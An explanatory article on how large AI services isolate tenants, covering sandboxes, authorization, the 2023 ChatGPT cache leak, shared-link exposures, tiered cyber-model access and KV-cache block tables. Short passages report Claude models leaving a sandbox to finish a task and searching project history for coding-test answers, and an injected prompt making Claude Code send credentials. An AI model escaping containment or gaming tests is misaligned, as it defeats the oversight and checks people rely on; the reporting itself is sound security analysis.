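# How large AI services isolate users, models and infrastructure: sandboxing and access control

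## What users of a large AI service share, and who can harm whom

A large AI service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, lets many people send requests over the internet to AI models that run in the provider's data centres. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT by December. Providers can't afford separate machines for each user, so they serve everyone from the same machines and software, an arrangement engineers call multi-tenancy. A tenant is the customer unit that the service has to keep apart from others, which can be a person, an organisation or a workspace, depending on the product.

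Isolation refers to the barriers that separate tenants from each other and from the provider's own systems. Online services needed these barriers long before chatbots, but AI services need more of them because their models now write and run programs, browse websites and act in people's email accounts. A barrier can fail because someone attacks it, a programmer made a mistake, or a model gets around it while carrying out an ordinary task.

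### The path of one request

Suppose a shop manager uploads a spreadsheet to a chat assistant and asks which products sold less this quarter. The app sends the message to the provider with a token, a piece of data created at login that ties the request to the manager's account. The same web servers handle every user's traffic, so the separation between the manager and other users depends on each later component reading that account identity correctly.

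The service then looks up the account and the earlier conversation. *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* (Zhang, 2026) describes a data system that OpenAI's users shared, one of the core systems behind ChatGPT and the developer platform. A single primary database accepted all the writes, and nearly 50 copies of it answered most of the reads. A cache in front of them held frequently needed data for faster access. Zhang does not list which records this system holds, and OpenAI has moved some write-heavy work to databases that split their data across machines, so the text of conversations may be stored elsewhere.

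Sharing a database creates two risks. A faulty lookup could return another tenant's data, and a heavy load from one source could slow the service for everyone. Zhang's account concerns the second risk, which engineers call the "noisy neighbor" problem. One query that joined 12 tables caused past high-severity incidents, and OpenAI now sends low-priority and high-priority requests to different database machines. In the year before the article, the database had one incident in the most serious class. That incident, which involved no attack or data leak, happened when more than 100 million people signed up for a new image generator within a week and write traffic rose more than tenfold.

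Next, the service assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process for this reply. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) lists its parts for OpenAI's Responses API, the interface developers use to access the company's models: the user's prompt, the prior conversation and the instructions for tools. A model server, a machine with specialised processors, runs the model on that context. It typically works on requests from many users at once and keeps intermediate results for each text in a store called the KV cache. The manager therefore shares the processors, their memory and the model with strangers, but the context should stay private to the manager.

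To answer the question, the model has to calculate, so it outputs a command to read the spreadsheet. The model cannot execute the command itself. Xu and colleagues explain that the API service forwards it to a container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine, and puts the result into the model's next context. This repeats until the model returns an answer without further commands. The container serves as a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Anthropic also uses containers for code that Claude runs in its chat product. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, each session gets its own container, with a file system that lasts only for that session, on infrastructure that the company keeps separate for this purpose.

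The files in a sandbox belong to one tenant, but the hardware underneath may be shared. Bhardwaj (2026), an engineer who builds this infrastructure at OpenAI, gives this as a main reason for sandboxing in the talk *From fork() to Fleet*, because sandboxes with other users' data may be running alongside in the cloud.

Some requests need the internet or another service. Xu and colleagues write that all outbound traffic from OpenAI's hosted containers passes through a shared policy layer that checks each destination. A model may also read or act in another service through a connector, for instance to fetch a file from the manager's cloud drive. The manager and other users share the same connector software, but the permission to open that drive is the manager's own.

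In September 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots. Each one has its own cloud computer for web tasks and monitors connected mail and calendars without waiting for a prompt, Mediasat reports. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 plug-ins and services are available. Giving each agent a separate computer removes one form of sharing, but an agent with access to a mailbox can still expose its contents.

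### Where the private data is

In today's services, the model does not absorb what people type during a conversation and repeat it to others, though this is a common worry. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set by training, and everyone who uses the same model uses the same weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual sequence with an imaginary coding assistant. The developer trains it, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it, and users then interact with the frozen version for months.

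How, then, can an assistant recall something from last week? *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) answers by separating three layers of memory:

- The weights hold a compressed and incomplete record of the training data. They stay fixed during ordinary use.
- The context holds the current conversation and whatever else the product has placed in the prompt. The model can use this material only while it remains there.
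- The product around the model holds logs, user profiles, documents and search indexes. The service selects pieces of them and puts them back into later prompts.

The paper locates many of the privacy risks in the product layer. So if an assistant mentions another customer's project, the first things to check are the lookup that filled the prompt and the data stores it reads from. The KV cache needs a separate check. *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes it as working memory, which becomes long-term memory only when a service explicitly stores and reuses it across sessions. Reusing the cache saves computation, but the service must then decide which users' caches may be reused for which other users.

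Even if a model's weights stay fixed while it serves users, the provider may use their conversations to train a later model. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed language models, cites research showing that text a model has memorised in training can be recovered from it. Sandboxing does not reduce this risk, because it arises from the choice of training data. Weights can also, in principle, change during use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) contrasts ordinary use of context, which leaves the weights unchanged, with test-time training, a research method that updates some of them while the model is answering. If a service let one user's session alter weights that other users share, it would open a new route between tenants.

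### Directions of harm

With so much in common, harm can travel along several routes, and a barrier against one may do nothing about another.

- **From user to user.** A person's code could break out of its sandbox and read files from a neighbouring one. It could also start processes in an endless loop until the machine has no capacity left, which is Bhardwaj's example of a bad neighbour.
- **From user to provider.** The same escape could give a user a foothold in the provider's infrastructure. What lies within reach then depends on what the provider has connected to that machine.
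- **From outsider to user, through content.** An attacker without an account can plant instructions in a web page or document that a model will later read, a method called prompt injection. Anthropic notes that a connector can pass a malware check and still deliver a poisoned file.
- **From the model to anyone.** A model may cause damage that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox in order to complete a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.
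- **From provider staff to user.** Employees run the databases, logs and machines. Someone whose job includes access to a log can read its contents without defeating any sandbox.

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents (models that take actions through tools) into three categories. The first is user misuse, in which someone directs an agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action that no one asked for. The third is external attackers, who work through tools, files or the network. Their methods include prompt injection and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

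These categories classify harms by cause, so one category can include harms in several of the directions above. User misuse, for example, can damage the user's own files or harm another tenant or the provider. The three categories also don't cover every risk in a whole service. They omit staff who look at data without good reason and ordinary programming errors that show one customer another's records. Anthropic was writing about agents and had no need to cover either, but a company that entrusts data to such a service should ask about both.

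An attack can fit more than one of these categories. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt looked like routine work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher was playing an outside attacker, but the instruction came from a legitimate user.

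### Likelihood, blast radius and scale

Anthropic splits the risk of deploying an agent into two parts: how likely a failure is, and how much damage one failure could do. Engineers call the second part the blast radius, which is everything that can be damaged or read if one component fails or an attacker takes it over. Anthropic says better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the possible damage has grown with the models' abilities and access. A year before publishing this assessment, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service. It now grants that access routinely. In April 2026, it withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the blast radius too large.

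For a service with many tenants, a simple formula combines the two parts with the number of uses:

expected people affected = sessions × chance of a boundary failure per session × people reachable per failure

This table is based on OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, assuming one session each. The chances and reach are invented because no provider publishes such numbers.

| Chance of failure per session | People reachable per failure | Failures per week | People affected per week, on average |
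|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 | 1.2 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 10,000 | 0.00012 | 1.2 |

At this scale, a one-in-a-billion event happens about once a week. Its reach determines whether it affects one person or thousands. As the third row shows, compensating for a wide reach with reliability alone would require reducing the chance of failure by a factor of 10,000. Even then, the rows would not be equivalent, because the third row's average of 1.2 people represents a single failure roughly every 160 years that exposes 10,000 people together.

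A provider also knows much more about how far a failure would reach than about how likely it is. To support a claim of one failure in a billion sessions with 95 per cent confidence, it would need about three billion sessions without a failure, and it would have to be sure of noticing every failure that occurred. On the assumption above, that is two and a half weeks of live traffic, so the test would involve real users. The provider can largely work out the reach from the design. If a container holds one session's files and no useful credentials, a failure confined to that container exposes one session's files.

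The formula has limits. People use these services more than once a week, and an agent may open several containers for one task, so the true number of sessions is higher. Failures also cluster. A bug in a shared cache can affect thousands of sessions within an hour and then none for years. The reach of a failure also depends on which part of the service fails. An escape from a sandbox to the machine beneath it exposes every tenant on that machine, and a fault in a central database could expose far more.

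### Hard limits and probabilistic safeguards

Providers reduce these risks with two kinds of protection. One is a hard limit, which restricts what a program can reach. OpenAI's guide to letting a model operate a desktop gives the example of a container that can connect to itself but not to external websites, other containers or the host machine's network. The model's output cannot get around this limit, because the connection does not exist. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise recommends that developers give separate environments to users who must not share data, because code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment offers.

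Training makes a model less likely to follow malicious instructions, and a classifier, usually a second model, is meant to detect and stop dangerous actions. Both reduce the risk of harm, but both sometimes fail. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode misses about 17 per cent of actions that exceed what the user wanted.

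These figures are reassuring for one person but less so for a whole service. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a million single attempts would give attackers a thousand successes. In the phishing exercise, the model-level defences also had nothing unusual to detect, because the user had asked for the action. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, namely a block on the outgoing transfer and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

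Hard limits fail when programmers make a mistake in the code or the rules, which leaves a gap that anyone who finds it can use repeatedly. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the failures came from the parts Anthropic built itself. Hard limits also make a service less useful. The chat product's disposable container protects other tenants well partly because it offers no lasting workspace and no access to the files on a user's computer.

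Any limit that leaves the product useful still allows some harmful actions. An assistant with permission to send email can send the wrong email, and a network rule would let it through as permitted traffic. For such actions, the provider has to rely on narrower permissions, the model's training and checks of individual actions. This is why Anthropic sets the hard boundary first and treats the probabilistic safeguards as a further layer within it.

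## Accounts, stored conversations and limits on use

A provider stores the shop manager's spreadsheet and messages alongside other customers' data. To show the manager only their own data, the service must identify who is making each request and check that identity against the owner of every record it reads. The same identity determines how much the manager may use the service and which of a model's riskier abilities are available to them.

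### From login to stored data

A request becomes tied to an account in four steps:

1. The manager logs in, perhaps with a password and a one-time code, or through the employer's own login system. Engineers call this authentication. A developer's program sends a secret API key instead.
2. The service issues a session token, and the browser attaches it to every later request.
3. The server works out from the token which tenant the request belongs to. It passes that tenant's identifier to each internal service that handles the request. Someone with a private account and a company workspace belongs to two tenants, so the person's name alone is not enough.
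4. Before returning a stored record, the service checks that the record belongs to this tenant and that this person may open it. Engineers call this authorization.

Session tokens come in two common forms. One is a random string that the server looks up in a list of open sessions, and deleting the entry ends the session at once. The other contains the account details and a cryptographic signature, so any server can verify it without a lookup. A signed token is faster to verify, but it keeps working until it expires unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens. In both cases, the service treats whoever presents the token as the account holder.

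A user logs in once, but a single request may read the chat history, uploaded files, a search index and several caches, and each of these needs its own authorization check. If a server confirms that a visitor has logged in but not that the requested conversation is theirs, anyone with an account can open any conversation whose identifier they know. Long random identifiers make guessing impractical, but they can still leak when people paste web addresses into emails or servers log them.

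Memory features need the same check. If the product has saved a note that the shop closes on Mondays, only the manager's own conversations should retrieve it. The model cannot make up for a missed check, since it receives plain text with no reliable mark of ownership. (A tenant check also only establishes whose memory a note sits in, and an outsider may have planted it there.)

Programmers can easily overlook tenant isolation in background jobs. When a service indexes an uploaded file overnight, no user is present, so there is no session token to check. The service has to attach the tenant identifier when it creates the job.

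### Three ways to keep stored data apart

Because programmers sometimes forget a check, it matters how much one omission exposes. That depends on how the provider arranges the data.

| Arrangement | What one missed check exposes | Where the remaining risk lies |
|---|---|---|
| One shared table, with a filter for the tenant | Potentially any tenant's records, and many tenants' records at once if the query returns a list | Every query has to include the filter |
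| A separate database for each tenant | Records of other people within the same tenant | A connection to the wrong database can expose everything another tenant has stored |
| A separate encryption key for each tenant | Unreadable data, provided that the requester's identity determines the key | The system that hands out keys |

A shared table is the cheapest option and the easiest to run. Some database software can add the tenant filter to every query automatically, a feature called row-level security, so a programmer who forgets the filter no longer causes a leak. The server still has to set which tenant each request is for. Servers reuse database connections to save time, so a setting left over from the previous request could apply the wrong tenant's filter.

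Separate databases remove most of that risk, but each one needs capacity, backups and upgrades. A provider could run them for its large business customers, but running one for each of a billion individuals would be impractical.

Encryption makes a record unreadable to the wrong user, even if it reaches them. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that applies this idea to the software that runs models. The system encrypts each user's data with that user's own key, and a small trusted component holds the keys. If the surrounding software attributes data to the wrong user, decryption fails and the data stays private.

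Giving each customer a separate encryption key protects against a missed access check only if the service decrypts records with the requester's key. If the service instead reads the owner's name from a record and uses the owner's key for whoever requested it, a missed check exposes readable text, just as it would in an unencrypted table. A provider's statement that it encrypts stored data is also little evidence of tenant isolation, because one key for the whole database protects against a stolen disk but does not separate customers from each other.

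### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the leak to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to communicate with Redis, which cached user information.

The library kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them for different users. Each connection worked like a pair of queues. The server put a request into one queue and took the next response from the other, relying on the order to match them. With two imaginary users, Anna and Ben, the failure went as follows:

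1. The server sent a request for Anna's data over one of the connections.
2. Something cancelled Anna's request before the server had read the response.
3. The connection went back into the pool with Anna's data still waiting in it.
4. The server picked the same connection for Ben's request and took the first response it found, which was Anna's.

Usually the leftover data was not the type the server expected, and Ben would have seen an error. When the type happened to match, the server accepted Anna's data as Ben's. The bug became a serious problem at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI changed its server software and inadvertently caused a spike in cancelled requests.

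Besides conversation titles, some users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window from 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the card's type, expiry date and last four digits, but not its full number.

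The 1.2 per cent figure describes possible exposure. Another person could see the details only if someone opened a confirmation email sent to the wrong address or visited the subscription page during those hours. OpenAI therefore believed the number of people whose data actually reached someone else was "extremely low", but it published no count. It also could not rule out earlier cases, although it had confirmed none.

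Both users in the example had logged in properly, and the server had requested the right record for each of them, so a check made before the lookup would have passed. OpenAI worked with the maintainers of Redis to fix the library and added a check that data coming back from the cache matches the user who requested it. This check also catches mix-ups with other causes. OpenAI also searched its logs for messages available to the wrong user and improved its logging to detect a recurrence.

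Encrypting each user's data with a separate key could have prevented this leak, as long as the server tried to decrypt each response with the key of the user it was serving. Giving each tenant a separate database would not have prevented it if the tenants still shared a cache in front of those databases.

### Shared conversations in search results

In the summer of 2025, strangers could again read some users' ChatGPT conversations, but this time the isolation had worked as designed. ChatGPT let users create shareable links to their conversations. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reported that a simple Google search found nearly 4,500 of these conversations, some about addiction, abuse or mental health. Users may have created the links to send to a friend or to find the conversation again later.

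A ChatGPT conversation became searchable only if the user ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* reports that smaller, greyer type underneath explained that this meant web searches. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, first defended the labelling as clear enough. After further criticism, he announced that the company would remove the option because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

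*Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The conversations included medical questions, business details and at least one password. Grok's share button did not warn users that a conversation could become public.

Anthropic had the same problem a year later. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) found business plans, infrastructure diagrams and clinical trial documents that people had made with Claude and shared by link. Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a list of shared pages and that nobody can guess the links. It said a page becomes searchable only after someone posts the link where a search engine can find it, such as on a discussion forum.

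In all these cases the authorization check correctly applied the sharing setting, so more tenant checks would not have helped. A public link lets anyone with the address read a conversation that only its owner could read before, and that includes a search engine's crawler. Providers can reduce the risk by limiting links to named people or to one workspace, making them expire, and instructing search engines not to list the pages. They have less control over copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how a researcher found chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, which saves web pages. Deleting a link does not by itself delete such a copy.

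The case for stronger isolation inside model servers has to rest on faults in those servers. Shi and colleagues cite the 2023 leak and the 2025 search results as reasons for it, but neither is good evidence, because OpenAI located the 2023 bug in a library for reaching a cache of user information, and the 2025 exposure followed from a product decision.

### Rate limits, identity checks and suspension

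Knowing which account sent a request also lets the provider limit what that account does. A rate limit restricts how fast an account can send requests. In one common design, each account has a balance of credits that refills steadily up to a maximum. Every request spends a credit, and the service refuses requests when the balance is empty. The most an account can send in a period is:

maximum requests = full balance + refill rate × time

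If the full balance is 20 credits and one credit returns every three seconds, the account can send 20 requests at once and at most 1,220 in an hour. A long document takes far more computation than a one-line question, so a provider may also count the amount of text, or cap the number of containers an account can run at the same time. The servers also need a shared count. If 50 servers each kept their own, an account could send 50 times its limit by spreading its requests among them.

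Quotas cap total use over a longer period, such as a month's spending. Both kinds of limit protect other tenants from one tenant's heavy use, and they restrict how much a thief can spend with a stolen API key. They also slow down attackers who need many attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They do little when a service fails to check that the data requested belongs to the tenant requesting it, because one permitted request may be enough to read someone else's data.

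Identity checks make accounts harder to obtain. An email address costs almost nothing, a phone number or payment card costs a little more, and an identity document is harder still to replace. Providers can reserve the stricter checks for riskier uses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations for Daybreak, the company's cybersecurity programme. From 1 September 2026, individual members also had to use a hardware security key, a small physical device that confirms a login.

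A provider can suspend an account that breaks the rules. A complete suspension has to block new logins, end open sessions, disable API keys and stop any agents still working for the account. A milder response is to restrict what the account can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes applying a stricter standard to accounts the company assesses as higher risk, so that the model refuses a wider range of their security requests.

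Detecting misuse often requires looking at several requests together, because someone can split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. Providers therefore have a reason to keep conversations that customers might want deleted. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it kept all prompts and responses for 30 days to look for misuse, and business customers objected. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* describes a compromise in which customers keep the 30 days of data on their own servers and Anthropic's automated systems check it there. If those systems find a problem, they alert both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic says it cannot open the flagged data. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that customers including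 Salesforce and Stripe were still testing the arrangement privately in November.

### Restricted access to risky capabilities

Some model abilities are useful to a few customers but dangerous if misused. For example, a model that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or a criminal break into it. Providers therefore check an account's permissions before offering such an ability, much as they do before opening a stored file.

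GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and developers access within days. Only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

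OpenAI intended to widen this access through Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for most defenders. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do advanced work such as controlled vulnerability research. The rules on OpenAI's help page for Daybreak at the end of November 2026 were narrower than the September plan suggested:

| Model | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
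| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it has to be on for each request. It is off by default in OpenAI's coding app. These controls apply least privilege, the practice of giving each person or program only the access its task needs. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model from November, requests made through the developer interface must also come from a network address on a list the organisation has registered.

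An account cannot use GPT-6 Cyber without approval. For ordinary users of Astra, OpenAI relies on training and classifiers instead. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

The choice of tier can greatly affect how many requests a model completes. In an earlier test, OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and only slightly more, 2.0 per cent, with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

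Anthropic used a different arrangement for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released together on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two models have identical weights. Fable is open to general users and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for people and organisations it has vetted. tbreak (2026) reports that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch.

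The public and restricted versions have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a bypass could give a general user abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted customers. Anthropic reported no evidence of a bypass in its most severe category for Fable 5.1. It chose a wide safety margin, knowing that the classifiers would block some harmless work. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing of the successor, Fable 5.2, and described its safeguards as equally robust.

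A provider can also offer a restricted ability through a narrower product. Every customer on Claude's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers cannot give the model arbitrary instructions through this product.

Access has widened since September. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that an organisation's tier in Anthropic's verification programme determines which security uses it may pursue. Data Ingenious, an Indian email company, announced its access without stating its tier or which employees could use the model. Even after vetting an organisation thoroughly, a provider may still depend on it to choose the right people. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from passing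 their access to their own customers.

### What account limits cannot stop

All of these limits apply to accounts, and an account does not reliably identify a person. A thief who takes over an approved account gets whatever access its owner had. A hardware key makes it much harder to log in with a stolen password, but it does not help if malware copies a session token after login. The registered network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber offer some protection against this, because a copied credential should fail from any other address. They would not stop an attacker who works through a computer inside the organisation.

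One person can also hold many accounts. In the rate limit example, ten accounts could send 12,200 requests in an hour instead of 1,220. Spreading a task across them defeats monitoring that examines each account separately. Providers can look for shared payment cards, devices or network addresses, but these signals produce false matches, since everyone in a university may appear to come from the same address. They can also miss a determined attacker, who can rent many addresses.

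Distillation means training a model on the outputs of an existing one. It requires large amounts of text, so a limit on each account encourages people collecting outputs to open more accounts. Anthropic has said that unauthorised distillation takes place on an industrial scale. Help Net Security reports the company's claim that techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data these collectors obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. Even after a 99 per cent cut, a collector would still get one per cent of the data and could try to make up the difference with more requests.

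Vetting also cannot establish what a customer will do once approved. Daybreak members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, but a request does not show who owns the target. A model that accepts a user's claim of permission without proof weakens the rule further. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it could not verify.

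A provider's tiers apply only to its own service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards, with no account to suspend. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports security researchers' complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who do this. The tiers keep a real advantage away from attackers while the restricted models are much more capable than the open ones. The complaint becomes stronger as that gap narrows, because the tiers then delay attackers less but defenders still have to go through the approval process.

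## How one model server keeps many users' data apart

The model server that works on the shop manager's question also holds other people's data in the same memory, so everyone's privacy depends on the server's records of which piece of memory belongs to which request.

### Batching and the KV cache

A model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word or part of a word (unrelated to the login tokens of the previous section). It processes all the tokens of the context first and then writes its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the graphics processor, or GPU, reads the model's weights from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic for one person's token. Serving software therefore groups requests into a batch, so that each weight is read once and used for all of them. If 50 people are waiting for their next token, one pass through the model can produce all 50.

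*Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) examined the code and documentation of the mainstream serving engines and found that all of them work in steps. Each step has a token limit, which defaults to between 2,048 and 16,384 in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. The engine fills a step with the next tokens of replies in progress and with new prompts in order of arrival, so the manager's question about sales may share a step with a student's essay and a law firm's contract.

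Batching alone does not mix these texts. In most of the calculation, each token is a separate row of numbers, and the weights transform each row independently. The exception is attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it. Attention needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, called its key and its value. The engine stores these in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them for every new token.

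Keys and values come from the user's text, so the cache is as sensitive as the conversation. It is also large. Shi and colleagues put it at 400 kilobytes per token for OPT-13B, an older open model, so a 2,000-token conversation takes up about 800 megabytes.

### The block table

vLLM divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and gives a request another block whenever it needs one. The length of a conversation isn't known in advance, and reserving the maximum for each one would waste most of the memory. A request's blocks can be anywhere in memory, so a block table has a row for each request that lists its block numbers in the order of the text.

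Suppose that Anna and Ben each have a request of 32 tokens on the server:

| Request | Tokens 0 to 15 | Tokens 16 to 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Block 7 | Block 2 |
| Ben's | Block 5 | Block 9 |

To find a token, the engine divides the token's position by 16. For position 20, the result is 1 with a remainder of 4. Entry 1 in Ben's row (counting from 0) is block 9, so the engine reads place 4 in that block.

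Suppose an error changes Ben's first entry from 5 to 7. When the model writes Ben's next token, attention reads the first half of Anna's text followed by the second half of Ben's. If Anna described an illness in that half, Ben's answer may discuss it. The server reports no fault, because block 7 exists and contains valid data. The error doesn't affect Ben's login, his prompt or the model's weights.

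In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted such entries. In seven models from four families, private text from one request appeared in the answer to another. They then tested the effect on the person whose own row is wrong, using 248 medical questions based on real patients' messages. The wrong entry replaced part of the patient's account with someone else's milder symptoms. Depending on the model and on which AI judge rated them, between 5.2 and 41.1 per cent of answers recommended less urgent care but still seemed to fit the patient's question, so the patient would have little reason to doubt them.

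The researchers caused such an error through faults in a computer's memory hardware, exposing data in 3 of 10 attempts and altering answers in 8 of 10. But they chose memory known to be susceptible, had their own program on the same machine and paused the engine while they worked. They also ran the model on an ordinary processor and did not demonstrate the whole attack on a GPU. Their result shows how much depends on one entry, but it is weaker evidence of a practical threat to commercial services. A programming mistake that wrote the wrong block number would have the same effect.

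The engine can catch corrupted entries by keeping a second, independent record of which blocks it assigned to each request. Before using an entry, it checks the entry against this record and rejects any mismatch. The developers of vLLM and of Sonar, a related engine, wrote patches that do this, and both stopped every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests. The check adds some work to each request. A provider could also give customers who do not trust each other separate serving instances, each with its own cache, but would then lose some of the savings from sharing machines.

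*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) describes serving systems that move the cache from the GPU to ordinary memory, local disks and remote storage, so they can reload it later instead of recalculating it. Each copy must keep its record of ownership. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) found that every connector it audited between an engine and a shared cache omitted details of where the cached data came from, so a model could reuse data produced under a different configuration. This lowered accuracy by up to 30 points on some tasks and to zero on others. The fault involved mismatched configurations rather than mismatched users, but it shows how easily such labels get lost between components. Adding the missing details caused no measurable delay when the engine reused cached data.

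### Protecting data from faulty serving software

The block table is one small part of a large body of code. As part of their work on GIFT, the research system that encrypts each user's data with a separate key, Shi and colleagues counted the lines of code and publicly reported vulnerabilities in six common components:

| Software | Lines of code | Reported vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 146,000 | 31 |
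| PyTorch | 2.4 million | 18 |
| Transformers | 615,000 | 4 |
| ONNX | 128,000 | 4 |
| TensorFlow | 1.9 million | 439 |
| Triton Server | 78,000 | 7 |

No server needs all six, but vLLM and its dependencies total 3.6 million lines of code, and developers made about 7,500 changes to vLLM in a single year. The table is a poor guide to which product is safest, because researchers find more flaws where they look harder and many flaws do not expose anyone's data. But with this much code changing this quickly, a provider should expect more flaws, some of which may let an attacker take control of the serving software.

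Shi and colleagues used a known vulnerability in vLLM versions before 0.8.0 to alter the lookup of memory blocks, so that every request used the first request's blocks. Two simulated users then introduced themselves as Alice and Bob at the same time, and the server greeted both as Alice. The GPU had carried out only legitimate operations, but with the wrong block numbers. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a trusted component, here the GPU, uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

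GIFT is meant to keep users' data apart even after an attacker has taken over the serving software. It exploits a division of labour inside the server. The ordinary processor, or CPU, decides which requests join a batch and where their data goes, while the GPU does the calculations. The software on the CPU can therefore do its job without reading the text:

1. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the user's key.
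2. The serving software arranges the encrypted tokens into batches.
3. A small trusted program, the monitor, decrypts the tokens just before they go to the GPU.
4. The monitor encrypts each new token with its owner's key before handing it back to the serving software.

Each token gets a random number before encryption, so two occurrences of the same word look different once encrypted. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, and the researchers changed fewer than 120 lines in each serving system they adapted. A large chat service would have to change much more, because it also reads prompts to search for documents and detect misuse. Those functions would have to move to the user's device or into the trusted part.

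The data has to be readable on the GPU, so the monitor records an owner for each stretch of GPU memory and marks the weights as belonging to the model. Before starting an operation, it checks whether any part of the result would combine two users' data. If so, it blocks the operation. Otherwise, it records the owner of the result. In the Alice and Bob example, the monitor would detect that Bob's calculation was about to read Alice's block and would not start it.

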